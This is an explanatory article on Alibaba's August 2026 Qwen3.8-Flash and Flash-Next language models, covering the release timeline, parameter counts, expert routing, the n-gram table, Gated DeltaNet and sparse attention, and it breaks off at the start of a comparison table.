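# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: the August 2026 releases that previewed the Qwen4 architecture

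## What did Alibaba release in August 2026?

Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are two versions of an AI model that the Chinese company Alibaba released on 26 August 2026. Alibaba sells the first as an online service and offers the second for download. Both take in text, images and video and answer in text. The release drew attention mainly because Alibaba promised strong results with relatively little computation. The model has 125 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 6 billion at each step. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that training took about one-ninth of the computation used for the predecessor, Qwen3.7-Plus. Flash-Next was also the first public model with the architecture that the team had planned for Qwen4, the generation that followed in November and December.

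Alibaba's launch statement, reproduced most fully in 紫牛新闻's Chinese newspaper report *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026), placed the model above Claude Opus 4.6 and close to Opus 4.8, both from the American developer Anthropic. It also announced a price as low as a third of what its Chinese rival DeepSeek charged for V4-Flash. The quality claims rest on the Qwen team's own tests. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was struck on launch day by the gap between total and active size, "125B parameters but only 6B active". He was already running compressed copies on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to promote its AI. OODA Loop's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs* noted that the company's e-commerce growth had stalled and that AI had become its biggest source of revenue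 growth.

The Chinese launch reports often use "Qwen3.8-Flash" for both releases. Qwen's model card, the document that accompanies the download, describes Qwen3.8-Flash as the official hosted version based on Flash-Next. The two differ in some ways, including the length of text they handle by default.

### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Flash-Next has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model writes its answer one token at a time, at each step computing the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the answer.

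Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They store what the model has learned, and they all take up memory, whether or not a given token needs them. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. Flash-Next is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so most parameters aren't used for any given token. The ones that are used are called active parameters. Alibaba's model names often give both numbers. For example, "397B-A17B" means 397 billion parameters in total, 17 billion of them active.

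Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list before passing it on. Flash-Next has 48 layers. Each layer first brings in information from other tokens, then processes each token on its own. The experts are part of this second step.

Attention is the standard method for the first step. The layer computes three short lists of numbers from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the values. When "it" refers to a dog mentioned earlier, for example, the layer can give the word "dog" a large weight while processing "it", however far back "dog" appears.

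This direct access requires comparing every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. At 262,144 tokens, a single pass of full attention compares about 34 billion pairs. While it writes, the model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in a KV cache that grows with the text. The Qwen team's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), starts from these two problems. Three-quarters of the layers in Flash-Next replace attention with Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The remaining quarter use Qwen Sparse Attention, which reads only selected parts of the text.

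Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, for instance by running commands on a computer. The technical report compares the base models of Flash-Next and its predecessor on fourteen standard tests, whereas the coding and agent scores that Alibaba advertised are for the post-trained model.

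FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are individual arithmetic steps such as a multiplication or an addition, and their total is the usual measure of how much computation a training run needed. That total is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Flash-Next has about a third of its predecessor's active parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens, so its training took about a ninth as many FLOPs. Alibaba's launch statement presented this as a fall of almost 90% in training cost, but the number of operations alone cannot establish how much money was saved.

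Flash-Next has open weights, meaning Alibaba published its parameters as files that anyone can download, run and modify. But companies that want to sell access to Flash-Next as a service need a separate licence from Alibaba, as Tenten's *Qwen Opens Its Qwen4 Architecture Bet Before the Model Family Arrives* (2026) notes.

### The Qwen family up to August 2026

Alibaba had previewed an architecture this way once before, with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which was released on 11 September 2025 according to Qwen's GitHub repository. The model had 80 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion were active. In Alibaba Cloud's accompanying post, *Qwen3-Next*, the team argued that models would keep growing in total parameters and in the length of text they handle, and that a new design was needed to keep this affordable. The design combined a mixture of attention types with a very sparse set of experts and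 several changes to make training more stable.

Five months later it entered the main model line with Qwen3.5, which appeared on 16 February 2026, first as a 397B-A17B model and by early March in sizes down to 0.8 billion parameters. Two Qwen3.6 models followed in April. Qwen3.7-Plus, the model the team compared Flash-Next against, again had 397 billion parameters with 17 billion active. The repository's list of open releases doesn't include any Qwen3.7 model.

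On 3 August, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, the first and largest model of the Qwen3.8 generation, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. It was at first available only as an online service. Alibaba released the weights on 12 August, the first time it had made a model of its top "Max" class available for download. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the launch, Max ranked fifth overall and second among open models on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 14 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model small enough to run on a single powerful machine.

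Flash-Next came out twelve days later and shares the Qwen3.8 version number, but its architecture is different. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post from the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, says that Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 paired Gated DeltaNet with gated attention, and that Flash-Next "plays the same role for Qwen4 that Qwen3-Next played for Qwen3.5".

Flash-Next keeps the mixture of experts and the Qwen3.5 pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Alibaba therefore overstated the change in its launch statement, which described the architecture as completely different from that of every earlier Qwen model. Flash-Next uses a different kind of attention in that fourth layer, widens the path that carries information from layer to layer to four branches, and adds an n-gram embedding, a very large lookup table for short sequences of adjacent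 tokens. The team also revised its training method.

The Qwen team said it released the Flash-Next preview to give outside developers time to prepare for Qwen4, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). Programs that run language models need new code for each new kind of layer, and LMSYS had worked with Qwen, Nvidia and AMD to have that code ready for SGLang on release day. In its statement, Alibaba also said it wanted the open-source community to test the design to help improve Qwen4. The model card describes Flash-Next as an "experimental preview".

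### Timeline of the release

The times below are Beijing time.

- 26 August, afternoon: a countdown on ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, pointed to a release at 11 p.m. TechNode reported the schedule at 14:46 and added that a second copy would come in FP8, a format that stores most parameters in 8 bits each. The team had not yet officially described the model's size or performance. Developers passing on news of the countdown nevertheless had the main specification already: 125 billion parameters, 6 billion active, and another 51 billion in the n-gram table. The launch confirmed all three numbers.
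- 26 August, 20:41: the first launch reports appeared, more than two hours before the countdown was due to end. By 21:35 紫牛新闻 was reporting that the weights were on ModelScope and on Hugging Face, the most widely used site of this kind. That wording came from Alibaba's statement, which the company may have written in advance, so the exact hour at which the files went up remains uncertain. The date does not: Tenten found them online on 26 August.
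- 26 August: the technical report came out with the weights or very close to them. The model card, of which Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* has a copy, links to the report on GitHub, and Tenten was able to quote its speed measurements in an article based on checks made that day.
- 26 August, late evening: Qwen3.8-Flash went into QwenWork, Alibaba's AI agent for office work, according to 钛媒体's *千问办公首发上线Qwen3.8-Flash，生成速度提升100%，Token消耗减少75%*. It powered a new Standard mode, which, as TechNode's *Alibaba's QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026) reported the next day, was open to all users.
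- 27 August, by 13:05: Qwen3.8-Flash was available through Alibaba's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model and pays by the token.

The launch-day reports conflict on the last date. At 20:41 on 26 August, 华尔街见闻's *阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* reported that developers could get the API on Alibaba's Qwen AI platform. One minute later, *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经), said the API was about to open. Tenten checked QwenCloud, another of Alibaba's sales channels, the same day and found the service still labelled "Coming soon".

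The clearest evidence is 界面新闻's *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026), which reported at 13:05 on 27 August, citing Alibaba Cloud, that the model was now on the platform, at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2.7 yuan per million output tokens. Alibaba had announced prices of 1 and 3 yuan the evening before. But Alibaba Cloud's product page, *qwen3.8-flash*, lists the lower prices for Beijing, which suggests that the report described the service as it opened.

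The API most likely opened on 27 August, though it is possible that it opened late the previous night. Alibaba's own pages do not fully settle the date, because the product page has no opening date. Vercel, an American company that passes requests on to many models, lists the release date as 26 August on its page *Qwen 3.8 Flash*, but that may be the date of the announcement.

### Headline figures

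Reports of the model's size differ because they count different parts. Most headlines give 125 billion parameters, which covers only the main model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, adds the n-gram table's 51 billion to get 176 billion. The model card, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* reproduces, lists another 4 billion for multi-token prediction, a small module that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. The three parts total 180 billion parameters, which matches the size of the download. Tenten found just under 360 billion bytes of weights in the file index, and the usual format uses two bytes per parameter.

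The figures below are for Flash-Next, the downloadable version.

| Feature | Figure | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 125 billion parameters | Everything except the n-gram table and the drafting module |
| Active parameters | 6 billion per token | The part of the model that computes any one token |
| N-gram embedding table | 51 billion further parameters | Learned entries for sequences of two or three adjacent tokens, which can sit in a computer's ordinary memory |
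| Multi-token prediction | 4 billion further parameters | A module that speeds up writing |
| Layers | 48 | 36 with Gated DeltaNet, 12 with Qwen Sparse Attention |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens | The native limit; a method called YaRN, which rescales token positions, extends it to 1 million |

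## How can a model with 125 billion parameters use only 6 billion per token?

Almost all of the main model's 125 billion parameters are in its experts, and each token goes through only about 2% of those experts. Every token uses the rest of the main model in full, including the Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, but these parts are small. The n-gram table holds 51 billion parameters on top of the 125 billion, but it adds almost nothing to the computation because the model reads only 2,560 numbers from it per token.

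### How a layer selects its experts

When a token reaches the mixture-of-experts part of a layer, the model represents it as a list of 2,560 numbers. By then the list reflects the earlier text as well as the token itself. Each of the 48 layers has its own router and its own 512 experts, and it processes the token as follows:

1. The router multiplies the token's list by a matrix of 2,560 by 512, which gives one score per expert.
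2. The layer keeps the ten experts with the highest scores and skips the other 502.
3. Each of the ten processes the same list and returns a new list of 2,560 numbers.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a weight derived from its score, then adds up the ten results.
5. It also adds the output of an eleventh expert, the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the scores.

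For a token's list x, the result is:

output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + p₁₀E₁₀(x) + g·S(x)

Here E₁ to E₁₀ are the selected experts, p₁ to p₁₀ are their weights, and S is the shared expert. The layer computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the token and uses it to scale the shared expert's output. Designers include a shared expert so that the other 512 don't each have to learn the same common patterns.

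An expert is a small network made of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 2,560 numbers into a list of 640. The expert applies a smooth function to each number in one list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to turn the result back into 2,560 numbers.

The next layer's router then makes a new selection, so a token goes through 48 selections in all. The same word can go to different experts in different sentences. Each layer has about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten experts.

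Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Training adjusts the routers and the experts together, and any specialisation emerges from that process. There is some evidence of specialisation in Flash-Next. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) used the model to solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks, puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. To save memory so they could run it on four small graphics processors (GPUs), they cut the experts from 512 per layer to 384 and then to 296. With a reduced model and a program-checking tool, they scored 56.67 on the hidden tasks, their best result with any model.

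The model can therefore do one narrow kind of work without a large share of its experts, but it matters which ones are deleted. The model lost accuracy when they selected experts only by how often it used them on the puzzles. The lists they drew up from coding data also differed substantially from the puzzle lists. This fits the idea that different experts handle different material, though the lists also used different selection criteria, which could account for part of the difference.

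Each token uses few experts, but a longer text uses most of them. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the average expert processes 40.

### Where the 6 billion active parameters are

Qwen's model card, which Unsloth reproduces, lists the dimensions needed to check both parameter counts. Each expert has three matrices of 2,560 × 640 = 1,638,400 parameters, for a total of 4,915,200. With 512 routed experts in each of 48 layers, the routed experts have 120.8 billion parameters. The eleven experts that a token uses in each layer have 54 million parameters, or 2.6 billion over 48 layers.

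That leaves more than half of the 6 billion outside the experts. The table below gives a rough count from the published dimensions.

| Part of the main model | Stored (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 120.8 | 2.4 |
| Shared experts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 36 Gated DeltaNet layers | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 Qwen Sparse Attention layers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gates on the path between layers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
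| Routers and the n-gram table's connection to the model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 124.5 | 6.0 |

The count leaves out two large matrices, each with about 0.6 billion parameters. The token embedding, at the start of the model, turns each incoming token into a list of numbers. The output head, at the end, turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding is a lookup, so it needs almost no arithmetic, but the model multiplies by the whole output head for every token it writes. Including the output head would bring the active count to about 6.7 billion. Qwen's figure of 6 billion therefore seems to leave it out, although the model card does not explain how the team counted.

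The parts that every token uses matter more than their size suggests. Kang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, compressed Flash-Next's parameters to about 4.5 bits each and measured how much worse it predicted text. Compressing only the routed experts caused practically no loss. Also compressing the matrices in the Gated DeltaNet and attention layers and the shared experts raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 3.9%. The matrices responsible for most of that increase held only 2–3% of the compressed parameters. Every token passes through the DeltaNet layers, so an error there affects all tokens rather than only those sent to a particular expert.

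A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. That comes to about 12 billion operations for Flash-Next, compared with 250 billion for a dense model with 125 billion parameters. This estimate excludes the operations that attention uses to compare tokens.

### How the n-gram table works

The token embedding holds one learned list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and that list stays the same regardless of the neighbouring tokens. The n-gram table holds similar lists for n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent tokens. Flash-Next looks up the runs of two and three that end at the current token. If the text contains "the Eiffel Tower" and each word is one token, the model looks up both "Eiffel Tower" and "the Eiffel Tower" when it processes "Tower". These entries can hold information about the phrase that "Tower" alone could not supply.

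A table with a separate row for every possible sequence would be far too large. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples. Flash-Next therefore uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence of tokens into a row number.

In a toy version with a 1,000-row table, the row for a pair of tokens is found by multiplying the first token's ID number by 31, adding the second token's ID number, and keeping the last three digits. The pair (17, 305) gives 832, so its entry is in row 832. The pair (49, 313) gives 1,832, which also leads to row 832. This is called a collision. Because the two unrelated pairs share a row, training on either one changes the numbers that the other receives.

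To tell such sequences apart, the model looks up each one several times with different calculations. If a second calculation multiplies by 57 instead of 31, the two pairs still share a row in the first lookup but go to rows 274 and 106 in the second. Flash-Next has sixteen such lookups, which engineers call hash heads. According to LMSYS, eight use the last two tokens and eight use the last three. Each returns 160 numbers, and together they make a list of 2,560, the same length as the model's own list for a token.

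*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, October 2026), a study of such tables, counts 320 million rows in Flash-Next's, or 20 million for each head. Each row holds 160 numbers, which gives the total of 51.2 billion parameters. The model reads sixteen of those rows for each token.

Because collisions are unavoidable and a phrase can mean different things in different places, the model checks the retrieved entry against the context before adding it. It converts the 2,560 numbers into a value, which is the information to be added, and a set of keys. It then compares the keys with its current representation of the token, which already reflects some of the context. The comparison produces a gate, a number that scales the value up or down. If the entry does not suit the context, the gate can reduce the value to almost nothing. After a short filter mixes in values from a few earlier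 positions, the model adds the result to the four parallel branches that carry information between its layers. This happens once per token, at the second layer.

### Why the table can stay in ordinary memory

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can work out all sixteen rows and start fetching them as soon as the model receives a prompt or writes a token, while the GPU is still computing the first layer. The rows have usually arrived by the time the second layer needs them. The table can therefore stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which leaves more GPU memory free. LMSYS tested this with up to four requests at a time and found practically no change in speed.

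Experts are much harder to move out of the GPU's memory. A router in layer 30 cannot select its experts until layer 29 has finished, so the software cannot know far in advance which ones to fetch. There is also much more data to move. At two bytes per parameter, the ten routed experts selected in each layer total about 4.7 gigabytes per token over the whole model, compared with about five kilobytes for the sixteen table rows.

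### Where the idea came from

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* credits earlier work, going back to 2021, for this kind of table. For keeping such tables outside the GPU, it cites a 2025 work by Google DeepMind, most likely Gemma 3n, a small model for phones and laptops. Gemma 3n looks up extra numbers for each individual token at every layer, a technique called per-layer embeddings. LMSYS uses the same name for the n-gram table in Flash-Next, even though that table feeds only one layer.

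The gate comes from Engram, a design that Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2026. DeepSeek has since used a much larger version in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to Han and colleagues, that model's tables hold 197 billion parameters and feed two layers, one near the start and one deeper in the network. A third model they studied, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 31 billion parameters in its tables.

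### Does the table make the model better?

The Qwen team tested the table by training smaller models with and without it. Its description of these experiments gives the number of training tokens per active parameter (300) but not the size of the models, so it is hard to judge how well the results carry over to 125 billion parameters.

In one experiment the team kept the size of the table fixed and varied the layer it fed. The model without a table averaged 45.44 on a set of standard tests, and the model with a table at layer 2 averaged 47.94. Its loss, the error in predicting the next token, fell from 1.585 to 1.541. (The reported averages are not the plain means of the nine scores listed beside them, which would be 45.99 and 48.46. The gain is about 2.5 points either way.)

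The choice of layer 2 mattered less than having a table. The team tried seven single layers, from the first to the 25th, and two combinations of layers. All nine versions beat the model without a table, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. There were no repeat runs to show how much the scores vary by chance, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence that a table helps than the size of the largest gain. Splitting the same number of parameters between two layers brought no consistent benefit. Layer 2 had the highest average, and it also gives the software time to fetch the rows while the first layer runs. A table in the first layer did almost as well but would not have left time for this.

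The gains varied by subject. With the table at layer 2, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 59.21 to 64.00. The score on MATH, a harder mathematics test, rose by a similar amount, and the score on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, rose by about two points. Scores on the two programming tests hardly changed, and on one of them six of the nine versions with a table scored below the model without one. These were small base models completing short programming exercises, so the results are weak evidence about the long coding tasks for which Alibaba advertised Flash-Next. But they give no reason to credit the table for Flash-Next's performance on those tasks.

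#### Making the table larger

The team then kept the experts unchanged and increased the number of entries in the table, measured as a multiple of the ordinary vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The results below include the mean of the nine tests, calculated from the team's scores. These means can't be compared with the averages above because two Chinese tests replaced the programming tests.

| Table size | Loss | Mean of nine tests | GSM8K (mathematics) | C-Eval (Chinese knowledge) |
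|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 |
| 20 times the vocabulary | 1.553 | 53.3 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 53.5 | 63.1 | 73.8 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 74.9 |

Loss kept falling as the table grew, but the smallest table produced most of the gain in the mean score, which then stayed level. Scores on the Chinese tests improved at every step, while mathematics scores fell back. Someone who looked only at loss would have chosen the largest table and used much more memory for little improvement in most subjects. The released model has 20 million entries per head, about 80 times its vocabulary, so its table is between the 50-fold and 100-fold versions in size.

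The team also tried several ways to use parameters more efficiently, such as merging similar tokens before the lookup and giving frequent sequences their own part of the table, but none consistently improved results.

#### Table entries or more experts?

Adding a table gives a model more parameters, so we would expect it to help at least a little. To test whether those parameters would have been more useful as experts, the team removed experts as the table grew, keeping the total number of parameters the same.

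Loss was lowest, at 1.197, when the table held a quarter of all parameters, but it was only slightly higher, at 1.202, with experts only. Test scores showed no clear improvement. The nine scores averaged 58.5 for the model with experts only, 58.2 for the model with the lowest loss, and 58.0 for the model with half its parameters in the table. Differences this small could easily be chance.

This gives little support to the stronger claims for such tables, such as the title of Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. The Qwen team's loss figures agree with earlier work that about a quarter is a good share for the table, but its test scores show no advantage over experts. The case for the table in Flash-Next is mainly practical, since it seems to be about as useful as the same number of parameters in extra experts and can be stored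 in cheaper memory.

#### What happens without the table

Han and colleagues tested the released model by making every lookup return zeros and leaving everything else unchanged. They ran 40 tasks with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Performance fell most on recalling facts.

| Test | With the table | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions (simple facts about people, places and things) | 37.2 | 20.5 |
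| PopQA (facts about both well-known and obscure subjects) | 36.3 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 95.7 | 94.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 86.8 | 85.9 |

A table of short phrases is well suited to storing facts about names, since a name is often two or three tokens long. The small change on MMLU is also consistent with this, because the test is multiple-choice and the model only has to recognise the right answer. The drop on HumanEval is two of 164 problems.

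This test probably overstates how much the table contributes. The rest of the model learned to work with the table during training, and a model trained without one would have stored some of those facts elsewhere. When the researchers removed the tables from LongCat-Flash-Lite, an extreme case, its MMLU score fell from 80.8 to 28.5, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Flash-Next relies on its table much less, and it keeps most of its abilities other than factual recall when the table is removed.

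### Which of the three totals to use

The 125 billion total covers the part of the model that does nearly all the computing. Adding the n-gram table brings the total to 176 billion, which is a better measure of how much learned information the model can use. The full download also includes the multi-token prediction module, for a total of 180 billion parameters.

The difference matters most to people who want to run the model themselves. SemiAnalysis points out that anyone who plans for 125 billion parameters will underestimate the download size by roughly a third.

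## How does the model handle long texts, and how much of its context can it use?

Flash-Next can take in 262,144 tokens at once, roughly 200,000 English words, or up to a million tokens if users switch on a setting. In the Qwen team's tests, it retrieved information almost perfectly up to the default limit. Beyond that, it still found distinctive facts most of the time but did poorly when it had to tell eight similar passages apart.

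Ordinary attention scales poorly to such lengths. A text of a million tokens needs 10,000 times as many comparisons as one of 10,000 tokens, and the model has to read the whole KV cache again for each token it writes. Flash-Next avoids both problems in its 36 Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers. The other 12 layers use Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), which still stores the whole text but reads only a small part of it at each step.

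### How Gated DeltaNet remembers earlier text

At every token, a GDN layer updates a 128-by-128 grid of numbers in each of its 48 parallel heads, rather than keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens. The grid links keys to values, so when a later query resembles a key, the grid returns roughly the value stored with it. Each grid stays the same size however long the text is, so every token takes the same amount of computation.

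A toy memory with only two slots shows how an update works. Suppose a text has given the price of apples as 10 and the price of pears as 4. The key for apples is (1, 0), the key for pears is (0, 1), and the memory S is (10, 4). The text then gives a new price for apples, 6. From the new token the layer computes a decay α, here 0.9, and a write strength β, here 0.8. It then updates the memory:

1. It multiplies the whole memory by the decay: S′ = αS = (9, 3.6).
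2. It looks up the current entry for the token's key k: S′ᵀk = 9.
3. It subtracts that entry from the new value v to find the error: e = v − S′ᵀk = 6 − 9 = −3.
4. It adds the error, scaled by β, under the same key: S_new = S′ + βkeᵀ = (6.6, 3.6).
5. It reads the new memory with the token's query q: y = S_newᵀq. A query for apples, (1, 0), returns 6.6.

Simpler designs of this kind only add new values to the memory, so they would now hold 16 for apples. GDN has replaced most of the old price, and with a β of 1 it would have replaced all of it.

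The decay also lowered the stored price of pears from 4 to 3.6, although the text hadn't changed it, because α applies to the head's whole memory. To keep information for a long time, a head must learn α values very close to 1. Keeping half of an entry for 100,000 tokens requires an average α of about 0.999993.

A fixed memory also has limited room. A grid with 128 rows can hold at most 128 keys that do not overlap, and a long text contains far more things to remember. In the toy memory, a key of (0.6, 0.8) for plums would overlap with both existing keys, so a query for plums would return 0.6 × 6.6 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 6.84, even though the text never mentioned their price. With many heads and layers, the model can hold much more than this example suggests. It still cannot recover every detail exactly, so a quarter of the layers use a form of attention.

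Before the update, the full layer also applies a short filter that mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. It scales queries and keys to a fixed length, which keeps the updates stable. Afterwards, it multiplies the output by a gate between 0 and 1. The original GDN used an unbounded function for this gate, but the Qwen team found the bounded one consistently better.

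### Does the model lose quality by using less attention?

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares three models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and each trained on 480 billion tokens. One uses full attention in all 28 layers. The other two use it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of them uses GDN and the other uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 128 tokens.

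| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | GDN hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| MultiPL-E (programs in several languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| EvalPlus (short Python programs) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |

The GDN hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests and the sliding-window hybrid on seven. The team acknowledges that the comparison cannot show which part of the design caused each gain, and reports only one run per model. Still, a lead of almost four points makes it unlikely that replacing three-quarters of the attention layers does much harm.

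However, all nine tests use fairly short texts, so they are weak evidence of how well GDN retains information from 200,000 tokens earlier. The team says the periodic attention layers are particularly important for long texts, but gives no scores for other ratios of GDN to attention.

The team also tried removing positional encoding from the attention layers. Attention compares tokens by content, so most models add information about position, usually with RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A hybrid can partly do without RoPE because its GDN layers process tokens in order.

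Removing RoPE made little difference during pre-training. After post-training, however, the version without it was substantially more likely to keep writing without finishing its answer. The team kept RoPE for that reason but did not publish the failure rates.

### How Qwen Sparse Attention chooses what to read

A QSA layer has a small extra component, the indexer, that decides which earlier tokens are worth reading. The indexer computes its own queries and keys, separate from those that the attention itself uses. For each token, the layer works as follows:

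1. The indexer computes an index key of 128 numbers for the token. Once it has four in a row, it averages them into a single key for that block of four tokens.
2. It computes four index queries for the current token and multiplies each of them with every block key. This gives four match scores per block.
3. It sets negative match scores to zero and adds up the four. A block with scores of 3, −1, 0.5 and 2 gets a total of 5.5.
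4. It keeps the 512 blocks with the highest totals.
5. The layer reads the original keys and values of all 2,048 tokens in those blocks. It adds up to three tokens from the latest block if that block is still incomplete.
6. It performs ordinary attention over these tokens, at most 2,051 in all.

The averaging affects only the index. As LMSYS explains, the attention itself uses the uncompressed keys and values, so it can still give one token in a block a large weight and the other three almost none. For texts of up to 2,051 tokens, the layer attends to every token and gives the same result as full attention would with the same parameters.

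#### A text of one million tokens

At the end of a million-token text, the indexer has 250,000 block keys to score. The layer then reads about 0.2% of the text. The published dimensions allow a rough count of the work in one layer for one new token:

| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Full attention over 1,000,000 tokens | 12.3 billion |
| QSA: scoring 250,000 blocks | 128 million |
| QSA: attention over 2,051 tokens | 25 million |

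By this count, QSA needs about 80 times fewer multiplications. Most of the remaining multiplications are in the indexer, which needs more as the text gets longer, while the attention step stays the same size.

With QSA, the work of processing a whole prompt therefore still grows quadratically. For each token, the indexer scores all the blocks before it, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the indexer's work. Using blocks of four tokens cuts this work to a quarter of what scoring every token would take.

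### How much memory the text takes up

QSA does not shrink the KV cache either. Any later token may select any earlier block, so each QSA layer has to keep the keys and values of the entire text. The model saves memory by having only 12 such layers.

Unsloth's copy of the model card gives the dimensions needed to calculate the size of the cache. Each QSA layer has two key-value heads with 256 numbers per key and 256 per value. At two bytes per number, the total for one token is:

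12 layers × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 24,576 bytes, or 24 KiB

A text that fills the native window of 262,144 tokens needs 6.4 gigabytes of memory, and a million tokens need 24.6 gigabytes. If all 48 layers used attention with the same dimensions, a million tokens would need 98 gigabytes. The indexer's block keys add about 3% to the 24.6 gigabytes.

The 36 GDN layers need the same amount of memory for any length of text. Their grids hold 28.3 million numbers in total, which take up 113 megabytes at four bytes each. This agrees with the figure in LMSYS's deployment guide. The GDN layers use less memory than attention would only when a text is longer than about 1,500 tokens.

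Storing the cache at lower precision shrinks it further. *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026), a project that runs a compressed version of Flash-Next on phones, stored keys and values at about 8 bits per number. The cache for a million tokens then took 13.45 gigabytes, including the index.

### How the team trained the indexer

The team pre-trained Flash-Next with full attention and introduced QSA only in a late stage, using sequences of 262,144 tokens. It followed two steps.

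The team first trained the indexer alone, on about 2 billion tokens, to predict how the existing attention layers distributed their attention across blocks of four tokens. To create the targets, it added up the attention weights from all the heads in a layer and gave each block the highest weight of any of its tokens. It then adjusted the indexer to bring its scores, converted into probabilities, as close as possible to these targets.

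Scoring each block by its highest attention weight instead of its average helps the indexer find isolated details. Suppose one block has attention weights of 0.30, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 0.10 for each token. The first block contains the most important token, but averaging would rank it below the second, with a score of 0.075 against 0.10. Using the highest weight ranks it first.

In the second step, the team switched on sparse reading and trained the whole model together with the indexer on about 200 billion tokens. In experiments with a smaller model of 35 billion parameters, accuracy fell clearly when the team used the indexer straight after the first step, then recovered to the level of full attention once the rest of the model had adapted. In Flash-Next itself, the prediction error with QSA stayed within about 0.0001 of the error with full attention.

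QSA did not lower the average score on short tasks. Across eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and programming, the average was 76.8 with QSA and 75.9 with full attention, a small gain that could be chance. QSA scored lower only on the multilingual test, by 0.7 points.

### How QSA differs from DeepSeek's designs

QSA builds on work by DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which an indexer scores every earlier token separately and the layer reads only the best-scoring ones. As *IndexCache* (2026) describes, that design selects 2,048 tokens and trains its indexer in the same two steps. The indexer's computation still grows with the square of the text's length and becomes a significant part of the total for very long texts. Qwen's blocks of four reduce this computation.

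DeepSeek also changed its design. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then select among the merged entries. This saves memory as well as computation, but the layer can no longer read those older tokens individually. To keep local detail, it also reads a small set of recent, unmerged tokens.

| Design | What the indexer scores | What the attention reads | What the layer stores |
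|---|---|---|---|
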